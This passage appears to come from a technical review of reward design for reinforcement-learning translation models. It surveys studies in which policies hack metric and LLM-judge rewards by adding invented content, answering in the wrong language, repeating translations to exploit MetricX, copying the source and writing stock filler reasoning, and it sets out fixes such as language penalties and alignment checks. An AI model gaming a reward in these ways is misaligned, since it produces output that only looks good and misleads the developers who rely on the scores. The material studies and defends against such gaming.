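reward = translation score + 20 · reasoning grade

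and other answers received zero. The method was expensive. The judge occupied half of the 16 graphics processors, and the GRPO run took about 2,000 GPU hours, compared with one hour for the preceding fine-tuning.

Halfway through training, the policy was writing in the style of classical Chinese literature, with words that are uncommon in modern Chinese. CometKiwi scores had dropped, but GPT-4o still rated the translations above those of the starting model. Wang and colleagues consider the style a bias of the judge, because it doesn't suit every kind of literature and makes the text harder for modern readers. They had included CometKiwi despite evidence that it works poorly on literature, and its falling scores were the clearest sign of the problem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made much the same error, even though they come from different developers.

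With the 100-point scale, the style had disappeared by the end of training and CometKiwi scores had recovered. A 5-point scale gave a similar result. With a 3-point scale, the style became stronger and CometKiwi scores stayed low. Wang and colleagues suggest that a coarse scale doesn't register small improvements, so the policy isn't rewarded for the first small reductions in an unwanted style. This is the problem of tied scores again, although one run per scale is weak evidence for this explanation.

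Human evaluators judged the finished policy a clear improvement. Five evaluators fluent in both languages picked the best and worst of four systems' translations, and each system's score was the share of times it was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst. On the main test set, GRPO raised the score for literary quality from −0.27 to 0.27 and the score for accuracy from −0.29 to 0.22. CometKiwi had detected the drift in style, but it rose only from 71.5 to 71.8 and so barely reflected the improvement that readers could see.

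The policy could also hack the reasoning grade. Without that grade, it soon stopped reasoning. When the researchers instead required at least 10 tokens of reasoning, the policy wrote stock sentences about needing to understand the text first.

### Classifiers that go out of date

A preference classifier learns from translations made before the policy starts to change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) show in *RIVAL* how quickly this can become a problem. To improve Qwen2.5-7B's English translations of Chinese video subtitles, they trained a classifier to prefer GPT-4o's translations to Qwen's. The classifier picked GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time.

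That figure reflects how easily the two models can be told apart more than how well the classifier judges quality. A policy can raise such a reward by copying whatever distinguishes GPT-4o's output, whether or not that improves the translation. In GRPO training, the reward kept rising, but by GPT-4o's own scores the policy first moved closer to the GPT-4o translations and then fell further behind. It had begun inventing content, such as adding "It's great!" to a subtitle about someone's flexibility. It ended up worse than a model that Li, Yu and colleagues had simply fine-tuned on the GPT-4o translations.

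They then alternated between training the policy and retraining the classifier on the policy's latest output, while keeping some older examples. These are the subtitle results:

| Model | Accuracy, scored by GPT-4o | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| Policy after round 1 | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| Policy after round 2 | 3.28 | 66.3 |
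| Policy after round 3 | 3.06 | 66.5 |

Retraining helped a great deal in the second round, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that fresh labels delay the decline. In the third round, GPT-4o's accuracy score fell while the CometKiwi score rose slightly, so a developer who watched only CometKiwi would have continued training.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the instability to training the classifier only on comparisons, and they gave it a second output that predicts BLEU. With this addition, BLEU and CometKiwi rose in every round on English–Chinese news text, in both directions. The experiment used different data from the subtitle runs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting BLEU. Training on English and Chinese also lowered CometKiwi for English to German, from 71.5 to 68.7 over the three rounds. Fine-tuning lowered it slightly more, to 67.9.

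Other researchers have used a fixed classifier successfully by combining it with BLEU and training gently. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Literary Translation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to translate literature from English to Chinese with

reward = classifier score + 0.05 · BLEU + format penalty

The classifier's scores mostly fell between −3 and 3, so 20 BLEU points counted as much as one point from the classifier. Because BLEU compares the output with a Chinese reference, it would penalise an answer in English. The researchers used a low learning rate and kept a KL penalty. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the LLM evaluator, GRPO raised the score from 65.7 to 67.3 out of 100. Training directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate classifier, lowered it to between 62.6 and 63.7. The study tested only one language direction and had no human ratings.

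### Self-rewarding and the judge's prompt

A policy can also act as its own judge, so no separate reward model is needed. *SSR-Zero* (2025) tested this for translation between Chinese and English, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. Self-rewarding worked better than using other LLMs of the same size as judges, but slightly worse than using COMET or CometKiwi as the reward. Combining self-rewarding with either metric brought further gains. This result fits the evidence from metric training that adding a second scorer with different weaknesses makes a reward harder to exploit.

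How well self-rewarding works can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, used self-rewarding as a baseline for translation from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. They trained two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and measured the results with COMET, which was not part of any reward. These are the averages over the six settings:

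| Reward | COMET |
|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 0.616 |
| Random numbers | 0.638 |
| Self-rewarding, first prompt | 0.714 |
| Self-rewarding, second prompt | 0.456 |
| Agreement among samples, measured by BLEURT | 0.719 |

With the first prompt, self-rewarding nearly matched the method that the paper proposes, which rewards each translation for its similarity to the policy's other samples. With the second, every one of the six policies ended up worse than its starting model. (The paper's text gives slightly different averages for the two prompts, 0.707 and 0.465, but the gap is about the same.)

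With the first prompt, the judge is told to give a decimal between 0 and 1, and to give zero to any translation that isn't entirely in the target language. The researchers also describe a separate rule for this baseline that sets the reward to zero for such output. With the second prompt, the judge is told to give written feedback and a whole number from 1 to 5. This prompt names the target language, but its rubric covers only accuracy, fluency and style. Wrong-language output and tied scores are therefore both plausible causes of the failure. Ichihara and colleagues did not vary the language instruction and the scale separately, so their results can't show which mattered more.

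A reward-by-metric table should count each prompt as a different reward, because a result for "self-rewarding" or "an LLM judge" means little without the prompt's wording and scale. The random reward is also useful to include. Policies trained on random scores gained 0.022 on average, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that a reward works.

### LLM evaluators and LLM-labelled rewards

Many of these studies use one LLM to evaluate a policy trained with a reward from another. If LLMs overrate the same kinds of translation, the evaluator will favour rewards trained on LLM labels. This would be a family error in the earlier error model.

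The results of Yang and colleagues partly fit that description. On the Chinese-to-English challenge texts, where answering in English does no harm, gpt-oss-120b gave its highest scores to the policies trained with the three rewards built on Gemini's labels. They scored between 84.3 and 87.3, compared with 83.4 for the policy trained with BLEURT and 82.6 for the one trained with CometKiwi. When BLEURT was used as the metric, all five policies scored within one point of each other. A shared LLM preference would produce this pattern, but so would better handling of idioms and slang, which BLEURT may not detect. Bias towards LLM labels can't explain the whole comparison, because gpt-oss-120b gave its lowest scores for the seven other languages to policies trained with two of the rewards built on Gemini's labels.

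Yang and colleagues checked the group judge's policies with several other evaluators:

- MetricX, where lower is better, improved from 6.02 to 3.41 for English into the seven languages.
- GPT-5.6-Luna raised its score on the challenge texts from 82.8 to 89.3 for Chinese to English and from 75.1 to 87.2 for English to Chinese. DeepSeek-v4-Pro gave even larger gains. These scores are for a variant trained on extra combinations of languages.
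- DeepSeek-v4-Pro also compared the policy's reasoning with 1,414 translation difficulties taken from human experts' notes. The share that the policy analysed correctly rose from 46.5% to 59.9%.

MetricX is the most independent of these evaluators, and its result makes it unlikely that the improvement over the starting model only reflects LLM preferences. On the English-to-Chinese challenge texts, however, MetricX gave a better score to Seed-X-PPO, an outside translation model of similar size, than to the group judge's policy (1.80 to 2.26), while both new LLM judges preferred the group judge's policy. None of the extra evaluators scored the policies trained on the other four rewards, so the evidence for the group judge's narrow lead over BLEURT still comes from gpt-oss-120b alone.

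The overlap is closer in the subtitle experiments of Li, Yu and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote the translations that the classifier was trained to prefer, and then graded the policies. It gave its own translations an average of 4.00, well above the average for any other system. A policy may therefore score higher partly because it writes more like GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores still showed the decline that the classifier's scores did not, so an evaluator with this bias can still help detect when a policy is getting worse.

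Changing the evaluator can also change the ranking. On Wang and colleagues' literary test set, GPT-4o gave their policy a score of 75.4 out of 100 and gave 77.4 to DRT-14B, a larger model fine-tuned on synthetic translations. GPT-4o used the same prompt that DeepSeek-V3 had used for the reward. Lin and colleagues later scored both models on the same benchmark with Claude Opus 4.5, which gave 61.2 to the policy and 58.4 to DRT-14B. The human evaluators had also preferred the policy. GPT-4o had graded a sample of 400 texts and Claude all 2,000, so the choice of texts may explain some of the difference.

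On stories by O. Henry, the judges disagreed in the opposite direction, with GPT-4o preferring the policy and Claude preferring DRT-14B on the 100-point scale. This case is less certain because *DeepTrans* lists identical GPT-4o scores for its policy on O. Henry and on a second book, which looks like a copying error.

Lin and colleagues found that four LLM evaluators ranked pairs of translation systems the same way 88.9% of the time but agreed much less on individual translations, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.36 and 0.62. This suggests that LLM evaluators are more dependable for detecting large differences between policies than for choosing between two of similar quality. Even high agreement could reflect a preference the evaluators share rather than translation quality.

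Evaluators that had no part in the reward are the safest choice. In *PEGRL*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such evaluators to test a method that trains a policy to translate and then correct its own drafts. The rewards for both the method and the baseline combined CometKiwi with chrF++ or BLEU. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro compared the two systems' translations of 998 texts in each direction, with the order of the translations randomised.

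| Direction | Gemini: new method preferred | Gemini: baseline preferred | GPT-5.2: new method preferred | GPT-5.2: baseline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Finnish | 540 | 310 | 627 | 361 |
| English to Turkish | 570 | 364 | 592 | 388 |
| English to Chinese | 495 | 394 | 540 | 449 |
| Chinese to English | 459 | 453 | 517 | 468 |

The first three results are too large to be due to chance, but the Chinese-to-English result is close to a tie. The metric scores also changed little in that direction, with CometKiwi falling by 0.2 points and XCOMET rising by 0.5. XCOMET is closely related to CometKiwi, so the LLM judges are the more independent check.

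This experiment compares training methods and can't show which reward is better, because both systems had the same kind of reward. The same design could compare finalists trained on different rewards, as long as the judges did not supply labels for any of them. It would still need another type of metric, because judges from different developers can share a preference, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did for classical Chinese.

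## Inspecting outputs for errors that the scores miss

Some of the worst effects of a reward are obvious to anyone who reads the translations but barely show in the scores. *Mending the Holes*, the 2026 study of GRPO on untranslated text, documents several of them. The researchers trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that translates between 101 languages, using MetricX-24 without references as the reward. They then catalogued the resulting errors and built a repaired reward, WALAR.

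### Errors that MetricX accepts

On the MetricX scale, one major error should cost about 5 points. Every output in this table scored better than that.

| Failure | Requested translation | What the model wrote | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | English to Chinese | A Korean translation | 2.36 |
| Paraphrase of the source | English to Chinese | An English rewording of a sentence about how the doorbell company Ring began | 0.66 |
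| Added content | English to Spanish | A translation about drug-resistant tuberculosis, plus a sentence on treatments that isn't in the source | 3.11 |
| Added and omitted content | English to Chinese | A claim that Ring used doorbells to attract customers, with no mention that its founder couldn't hear his own | 3.70 |
| Repeated translation | English to Chinese | A Chinese translation, the heading "Chinese translation:", and the same translation again | 2.91 |

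An exact copy of the source can score even higher than a paraphrase. The researchers report that it gets a perfect score because MetricX, like CometKiwi, has no information about the target language. Google had already tried to fix some of the metric's weaknesses by adding synthetic training examples of empty, unrelated and shortened translations, among others, but none in the wrong language (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024, *MetricX-24*).

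Repeating the translation exploits the metric's input format. MetricX-24 can score a translation against the source, a reference or both, and it takes all the texts as one joined input. If the policy writes its translation twice, the input looks like a source, a translation and a reference that matches the translation exactly. Google had trained the metric to give such inputs a perfect score.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They could, for example, have scored the same outputs with a QE model that never takes references. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) gives the explanation some indirect support. In a smaller version of MetricX-24, replacing the reference with a wrong one worsened the score by 12.4 points on average, while replacing the source worsened it by about 9.2 points, so a false reference could have a large influence on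 the score.

Google's tests would have shown little sign of this problem. Without references, MetricX-24 scored a translation higher than the same translation written twice in 98% of test pairs. Those pairs had only a space between the copies, whereas the policy also wrote a heading, which may have made the second copy look more like a reference.

In preliminary experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated its translation every time, but the 8-billion-parameter models did not. Testing a reward on a smaller policy can therefore reveal different failures from those in the full-sized run.

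### Similar failures with older QE models

*Mending the Holes* doesn't give scores for correct translations of its example sentences, so the examples don't show that MetricX scored the errors higher. An earlier study, *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), makes this comparison for COMET-QE, using a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky that was to be translated into English. The correct translation scored 2.84, a German translation scored 4.58, and the correct translation followed by five invented rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60.

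The training method of He and colleagues sampled eight translations of each source and fine-tuned the policy on the one with the highest reward, so the policy could learn an error from a single bad translation that the reward model overrated. Such errors were rare at first but could increase sharply late in training. To prevent this, they excluded any translation that was in the wrong language or unusually long or short for its source.

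The table shows average scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model in four directions between English, Ukrainian and Czech.

| Training | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| COMET-QE as the reward | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| COMET-QE with both checks | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

Without the checks, COMET rose while the other two metrics fell sharply. He and colleagues read the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors, which COMET probably did not detect because it is so similar to COMET-QE. From Czech to Ukrainian, the policy trained without checks scored higher on COMET than the one trained with them (73.8 against 72.0), although its BLEURT score was 25 points lower. Training without the checks did not fail in every translation direction, and from English to Ukrainian it raised BLEURT from 70.2 to 72.5.

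The checks did not always help. When UniTE was the reward and NLLB translated between English and German or Chinese, average BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the checks and to 60.5 with them. He and colleagues suspect errors that neither check detects, such as invented content, which they say is hard to identify automatically.

### The WALAR reward

WALAR adds a language check and a measure of how completely the translation covers the source. With the sign of MetricX reversed so that higher is better, the reward is

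−25, if the translation is in the wrong language

−MetricX + α · alignment, otherwise

with α set to 20. The alignment score is

alignment = 2A / (m + n)

where *m* is the number of words in the source, *n* is the number in the translation, and A is the number of matched pairs. (The paper writes this as an F1 score, which simplifies to the same thing.) An embedding model represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, and a source word and a translated word count as a pair if their representations are similar enough.

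Suppose a 20-word source has a 20-word translation with 16 matched pairs. The alignment score is 32/40 = 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. If the policy adds 10 words that match nothing in the source, the score falls to 32/50 = 0.64 and the bonus to 12.8. If it instead drops five words, four of them matched, the score falls to 24/35 and the bonus to 13.7. Both changes now reduce the bonus, even if MetricX doesn't detect them.

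Copied source words match the source perfectly, so the alignment score alone would reward copying. The researchers therefore mask passages in other languages before computing that score. The penalty of −25 is the worst score MetricX can give, so an answer in the wrong language can never score higher than one in the right language.

A penalty this large has a side effect under GRPO. Suppose seven translations in a group score between 9 and 11, and the eighth, in the wrong language, scores −25. The eighth lowers the mean so much that the other seven all get positive advantages, between about 0.3 and 0.5. From this group, the policy learns to use the right language but learns very little about which of the seven translations is best.

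The next table compares the rewards on 1,414 language directions. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that uses the same tokenizer for every language. The researchers gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.07 |
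| MetricX with language penalty | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

(The 0.07 may be on a scale of 0 to 1, where it would fit the 7.6% of outputs in the right language. The paper's main results also give the starting model a lower xCOMET score, 65.0.)

When MetricX was the only reward, nearly all the output was in the wrong language. Adding the language penalty fixed this, even without word alignment. *Mending the Holes* describes WALAR as the best reward on both metrics, but in its results the reward without word alignment scores slightly higher on xCOMET. The case for adding word alignment therefore depends on spBLEU and length.

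The researchers attribute the low spBLEU score of the model trained with the simpler reward to added content. Average length doesn't confirm this, because the starting model's translations were longer and scored four points higher on spBLEU. A few extremely long outputs may have raised the starting model's average, while the trained model may have added a little to many of its translations. The distribution of lengths would show whether this happened.

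The wrong-language figures are also open to a form of metric interference, because the same program, GlotLID, identified languages for both the reward and the evaluation. If GlotLID mistakes one language for another, the policy can learn to exploit the mistake and the evaluation will not detect it.

### Choosing the alignment weight

The researchers chose α by training with six values and scoring each policy on a validation set. All six runs included the language penalty.

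| α | spBLEU (higher is better) | xCOMET (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | 4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | 5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | 5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | 5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | 5.35 |

Between 0 and 20, spBLEU rose by nearly 7 points while the scores on both neural metrics got worse. The researchers went by spBLEU because they consider it more reliable for languages with little data, since it follows fixed rules. They also suspect that training on a neural metric inflates neural scores.

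The concern about inflation is well founded for MetricX. Raising α makes MetricX a smaller part of the reward, so its score would probably get worse even if the translations did not. The concern is weaker for xCOMET, which was not in the reward. However, He and colleagues note that most open metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings, so xCOMET and MetricX may share errors. xCOMET also scored a translation 81 out of 100 despite an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training. Its scores may therefore understate the improvement when a policy stops padding its translations.

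spBLEU isn't neutral either. The alignment score favours word-for-word translations, which may share more wording with the reference than free translations do. A policy could therefore gain on spBLEU by becoming more literal, without becoming more accurate or natural. So raising α probably favours spBLEU for the same kind of reason that lowering it favours MetricX.

The 2025 WMT results partly support the claim about reliability. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic scorers agreed poorly with people for low-resource languages. Metrics not trained on human ratings, such as chrF, did best on single segments, but spBLEU was not among the top three. On that evidence, chrF would have been a better tie-breaker than spBLEU.

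The conflict between spBLEU and xCOMET is also smaller than the comparison of α = 0 with α = 20 suggests. Raising α from 0 to 5 produced 80% of the spBLEU gain and also improved xCOMET. The two metrics disagree only from 5 to 20, where spBLEU rose by 1.4 points and xCOMET fell by 1.5. The results give good reason to use some word alignment, but little reason to choose an α of 20 over 5.

At 25, all three metrics got worse and spBLEU fell by 3 points. Each value has only one result, so this could be an unlucky run. If the drop is real, 20 is a risky setting to use with a new model, where the drop might start at a slightly lower value. A value of 10 would reduce spBLEU by only half a point and leave more room for error.

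Having people compare the policies trained with α at 5 and at 20 would be the most direct way to settle the choice. An LLM judge that isn't part of the reward would be a cheaper substitute. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as such a judge, but report its scores only for the starting model (57.3 out of 100) and the finished policy (67.0).

### What the human comparison tested

Native speakers compared the WALAR policy's translations with the starting model's, without knowing which was which.

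| Direction | Preferred WALAR | Tie | Preferred starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

This is good evidence that training helped in these two directions, especially into Kannada. It doesn't show that WALAR is the best of the rewards, because nobody rated the policy trained on MetricX with only the language penalty, which might also have beaten the starting model. He et al. used the same design, and professional translators judged their policy better than or tied with the starting model in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English.

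MetricX improved from 7.42 to 5.40 in the main results, but this is weak evidence of better translation because MetricX was also the reward. The evaluation version had access to a reference translation, which makes it harder to exploit, but it is the same trained model as the reward. Gemini's scores also improved, and they are more independent of the reward.

### Checks for every policy

Simple programs can detect most of the failures described above. The developer can add a column to the reward-by-metric table for each check, showing the percentage of outputs it flags.

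| Check | Flag an output if | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language | All or part of it is in a language that the user didn't request | Short texts, foreign names, closely related languages |
| Length ratio | It is much longer or shorter, relative to the source, than references usually are | Headings, abbreviations |
| Duplicates | It repeats a long passage, or is identical to the output for a different source | Slogans, lyrics, standard phrases |
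| Copied source | It shares a long run of words with the source | Titles, addresses, computer code |
| Names and numbers | A name or number in the source has no counterpart in it | Converted units, numbers written as words |

Running the checks on the human references as well shows how common false alarms are. If a language identifier flags 4% of the references, a rate of 5% for the policy is no cause for concern. The developer should calculate the rates separately for each language, because averages can hide large differences. Initially, about 17% of LLaMAX's translations into Swahili were in the wrong language, compared with only 0.3% of those into English.

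Identifying the main language of an output isn't always enough. WALAR found that GlotLID struggled with translations that mixed two languages, and added a second program, MaskLID, to find the foreign passages. Language identifiers are also less reliable for languages with very little data. If one identifier is part of the reward, the evaluation should use another.

**Length ratio.** The limits need to be wider for evaluation than for training. He and colleagues set theirs to cover only the most common half of the length ratios in their training data. Limits that narrow would reject about half of ordinary human translations, which does little harm when training needs only one good candidate out of eight. For evaluation, a range that covers 98% of references would be more useful. No range will catch an output like the Ring translation if the invented content is about as long as what it replaces.

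Searching each output for duplicated text catches the repeated translations that MetricX scored too highly. Comparing outputs for different sources catches universal translations such as the hotel review.

**Copied source.** *Translation with Thought* reports that a policy trained on a semantic reward learned to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source. The researchers responded by combining COMET with BLEU and adding a repetition penalty. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues included LaBSE in their reward to discourage unfaithful translations, but LaBSE can also reward copying, because an exact copy of the source has the same representation as the source and so gets the highest possible similarity.

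**Names and numbers.** Neural metrics can overlook wrong names and numbers in an otherwise good translation. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used COMET to choose among sampled translations and found that many of the chosen translations had names or numbers that differed from both the source and the reference. Retraining COMET on synthetic examples did not fully solve the problem. The repeated translation that MetricX scored too highly also changed a name, from USA Gymnastics to the "American Sports Association".

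A program can easily compare digits, provided it allows for decimal commas, other numeral systems and Chinese counting in units of ten thousand. It would still wrongly flag "25% off" as a mistranslation of the Chinese "seven-five" discount, which means 75% of the full price. Names are harder to check because many have an established translation that looks nothing like the original.

Since wrong-language and length errors can surge late in training, the developer should run the checks on every saved checkpoint. The checks catch only known kinds of error, so someone also has to read the translations, preferably starting with outputs whose reward rose sharply during training while a held-out metric fell. A random sample is useful too, but it can miss rare errors. An error absent from 100 randomly chosen outputs could still affect up to about 3% of all outputs.

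## Whether other metrics agree with people once one has been optimised

A held-out metric helps a developer choose a reward only if it still agrees with people after the translations have been optimised for another metric. Testing this takes human ratings of many optimised translations, and producing these by training a policy on every metric would take a lot of compute. Selection provides evidence with less compute, because a fixed model produces many translations of each source text and a metric is used to pick one.

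### Selecting translations instead of training

QE reranking is best-of-n sampling with a QE model as the reward. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does the same job with a reference-based metric. Since no reference exists at this point, the candidates serve as references for one another. From *n* candidates, MBR keeps the translation *y* with the highest value of

(1/n) · Σ u(y, y_j), summing over all the candidates y₁ to y_n

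where *u* is the metric. With 128 candidates, this takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores per source, compared with 128 for QE reranking. Neither method needs training, and a developer can reuse the same candidates for every metric.

A metric that does well in selection may still fail as a reward. Selection and training both favour whatever the metric overrates, but selection limits how far the output can move from the model's ordinary sampling. The metric can only pick a translation that appears among the *n* candidates, so selection makes any translation at most *n* times as likely as before. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling therefore can't exceed log *n*, which is 4.9 for 128 candidates and 6.9 for 1,000. Training has no such limit, and it can also make a rare error common across many sentences, as when the policy trained on BLEURT produced the same hotel review for hundreds of different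 sources.

In other respects selection is the harder test for a metric. The metric picks the translations that the developer then evaluates, whereas a trained policy has to score well on new texts. MBR also compares each candidate with other machine translations, so a mistake that most of them share counts in a translation's favour.

### Single metrics and combined metrics

In 2024, researchers compared a wide range of metrics by using each one to choose among 128 translations of each source sampled from Google's Gemini. Raters then marked MQM errors in the chosen translations of 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. The same rater judged every translation of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters could not distort the comparison.

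Selecting translations with MetricX improved the average scores on most of the other neural metrics, but human raters disagreed with those metrics. Translations picked with MetricX-QE, the version without references, scored better than greedy decoding on the reference-based MetricX, two versions of XCOMET and three of CometKiwi. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and uses no metric. The table gives the raters' average error scores over the six language pairs, where lower is better.

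| Translation | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Selected by MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Selected by average rank over many metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
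| Selected by several QE metrics, then several reference-based ones | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Human raters found translations selected by MetricX-QE significantly worse than greedy decoding (p < 0.01), although at least six automatic metrics had rated them better. The difference between selection by MetricX and greedy decoding could be due to chance. Other single metrics did no better in the language pairs where raters tested them. CometKiwi-XXL raised the error score for English to German from 2.22 to 2.96, and XCOMET-XXL raised it for Chinese to English from 2.56 to 3.04. COMET-22 was slightly better than greedy decoding for English to German and slightly worse for Chinese to English, but neither difference was significant. Metrics built for particular regions had the same problem. IndicCOMET, built for Indian languages, raised the error score for Malayalam from 1.74 to 2.29.

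Selecting with MetricX reduced errors of style, terminology and local convention (grouped as "other" in the table) but increased accuracy errors. The trade-off was especially poor from Chinese to English, where fluency errors fell from 0.42 to 0.28 but accuracy errors rose from 1.72 to 2.57. In one Chinese text, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller says it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, which the rater gave 10 points for accuracy errors. It still scored better than the greedy translation on both metrics when they used the real reference, so checking either metric's choice with the other would not have caught the mistake. CometKiwi-XXL and COMET-22 scored it lower than the greedy translation.

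Such disagreements are the reason for combining metrics. In selection by average rank, each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the candidate with the lowest average rank is selected. A translation ranked 0 by one metric and 60 by another averages 30, so it loses to one that both rank 10. Using ranks also avoids adding scores that are on different scales. Both broad combinations in the table beat greedy decoding with p < 0.001.

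Variety seems to matter more than simply adding a second metric. MetricX-QE followed by MetricX only equalled greedy decoding, as one would expect if the two share errors. Lexical metrics, however, added almost nothing to the average of ranks, which scored 1.28 without them. The earlier evidence for combining metrics as a training reward, from BLEURT and COMET, rested on automatic scores alone. These human ratings support combining metrics, but only for selection.

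The broad combinations in the table used only metrics that permit commercial use, which left out the XCOMET and CometKiwi families. The researchers report that these two held-out families scored such combinations above selection by any single metric outside them. People agreed with that order. The held-out metrics made a more limited error when they also scored translations chosen by MetricX-QE above the greedy ones. In this experiment, held-out metrics were better at comparing optimised translations with each other than at showing whether optimisation had helped.

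The metrics' scores for single translations correlated weakly with human scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 for English to German, and from 0.04 to 0.34 for Chinese to English. Some of this weakness is unavoidable when most of the translations are good and differ by only an error or two.

### Why BLEURT did better in 2021

An earlier experiment had a much more favourable result. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used several metrics to select translations from 1,000 samples per source, and paid professional translators to mark errors. Their translation model had 375 million parameters and was typical of its time. From English to German, beam search had an MQM error score of 2.03. Selection with two versions of BLEURT lowered it to 1.57 and 1.66, both significant improvements. From German to English,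 BLEURT also had the lowest error scores, but the differences were too small to be significant.

A developer relying on the other metrics would have misjudged these translations. Selecting with the older version of BLEURT lowered BLEU from 34.3 to 29.2, chrF by 2.5 points and YiSi by 1 point, but people found fewer errors. Selecting with YiSi left BLEU and the newer BLEURT almost unchanged and raised chrF slightly, but the error score from human evaluation rose from 2.03 to 2.45.

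Better translation models may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. In 2021, the English-to-German human reference had an error score of 0.39, about a fifth of the model's, so selection had many errors to remove. In 2024, Gemini's greedy translations had fewer marked errors than the references in five of the six language pairs. The 2024 researchers suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency and style, which current models already handle well, and that the metrics' biases now outweigh any remaining gains.

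The error counts from 2021 support only part of this explanation. From English to German, BLEURT selection cut major errors of inappropriate terminology from 151 to 98 and of awkward style from 66 to 46. But mistranslations also fell, from 70 to 58, and omissions from 18 to 7. BLEURT therefore improved accuracy, whereas the single metrics in 2024 mostly reduced it.

A weak model doesn't guarantee higher human ratings either. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the selection with a model of 93 million parameters, BLEURT rose by 0.8 points but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 6. Selection seems to need a model that produces sound candidates but still has room to improve.

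The choice of metric may matter too, but nobody rated BLEURT's selections in 2024. The researchers estimated how BLEURT would have done from its correlation with the human scores they had collected for other selections, and concluded that a different metric was unlikely to have changed the result. For English to German, though, BLEURT's correlation under MBR conditions was 0.134, compared with 0.089 for MetricX, and no single metric did better. BLEURT might therefore have done better than MetricX in this language direction, where it succeeded in 2021, but confirming that would require new human ratings.

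QE reranking failed even in 2021. The table shows English-to-German results for the larger model, with human ratings from 0 to 6.

| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT (older version) | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| Selected by BLEURT (newer version) | 25.4 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Selected by COMET-QE 2020 | 20.1 | 10.2 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
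| Selected by COMET-QE 2021 | 15.2 | −12.4 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Each version of COMET-QE gave high scores to the translations the other chose, while people and the older BLEURT gave them lower scores. Freitag and colleagues found that some of these translations had serious errors or no connection to the source. They point out that MBR gives such a candidate a low score because it differs from all the others, and that QE reranking has no similar safeguard. BLEU would have been a poor guide here, since it fell by 9 points when quality improved and by 14 when quality declined.

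### How interference spreads to other metrics

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* directly measures how far interference spreads, starting with a mild form of optimisation. The researchers trained four copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation pairs each. One copy received a random sample from a pool of 10 million pairs. The other three each received the pairs that one metric (CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX) scored highest without using reference translations. In English-to-Chinese translation, the model trained on each metric's selection scored best on that metric.

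The metrics, including lexical ones, agreed on most improvements over random data, so filtering probably helped. The paper warns that interference makes it hard to tell which filter is best, but the metrics not used for filtering give some indication. BLEURT, BLEU, chrF and COMET all scored the CometKiwi filter highest, and only COMET is closely related to CometKiwi.

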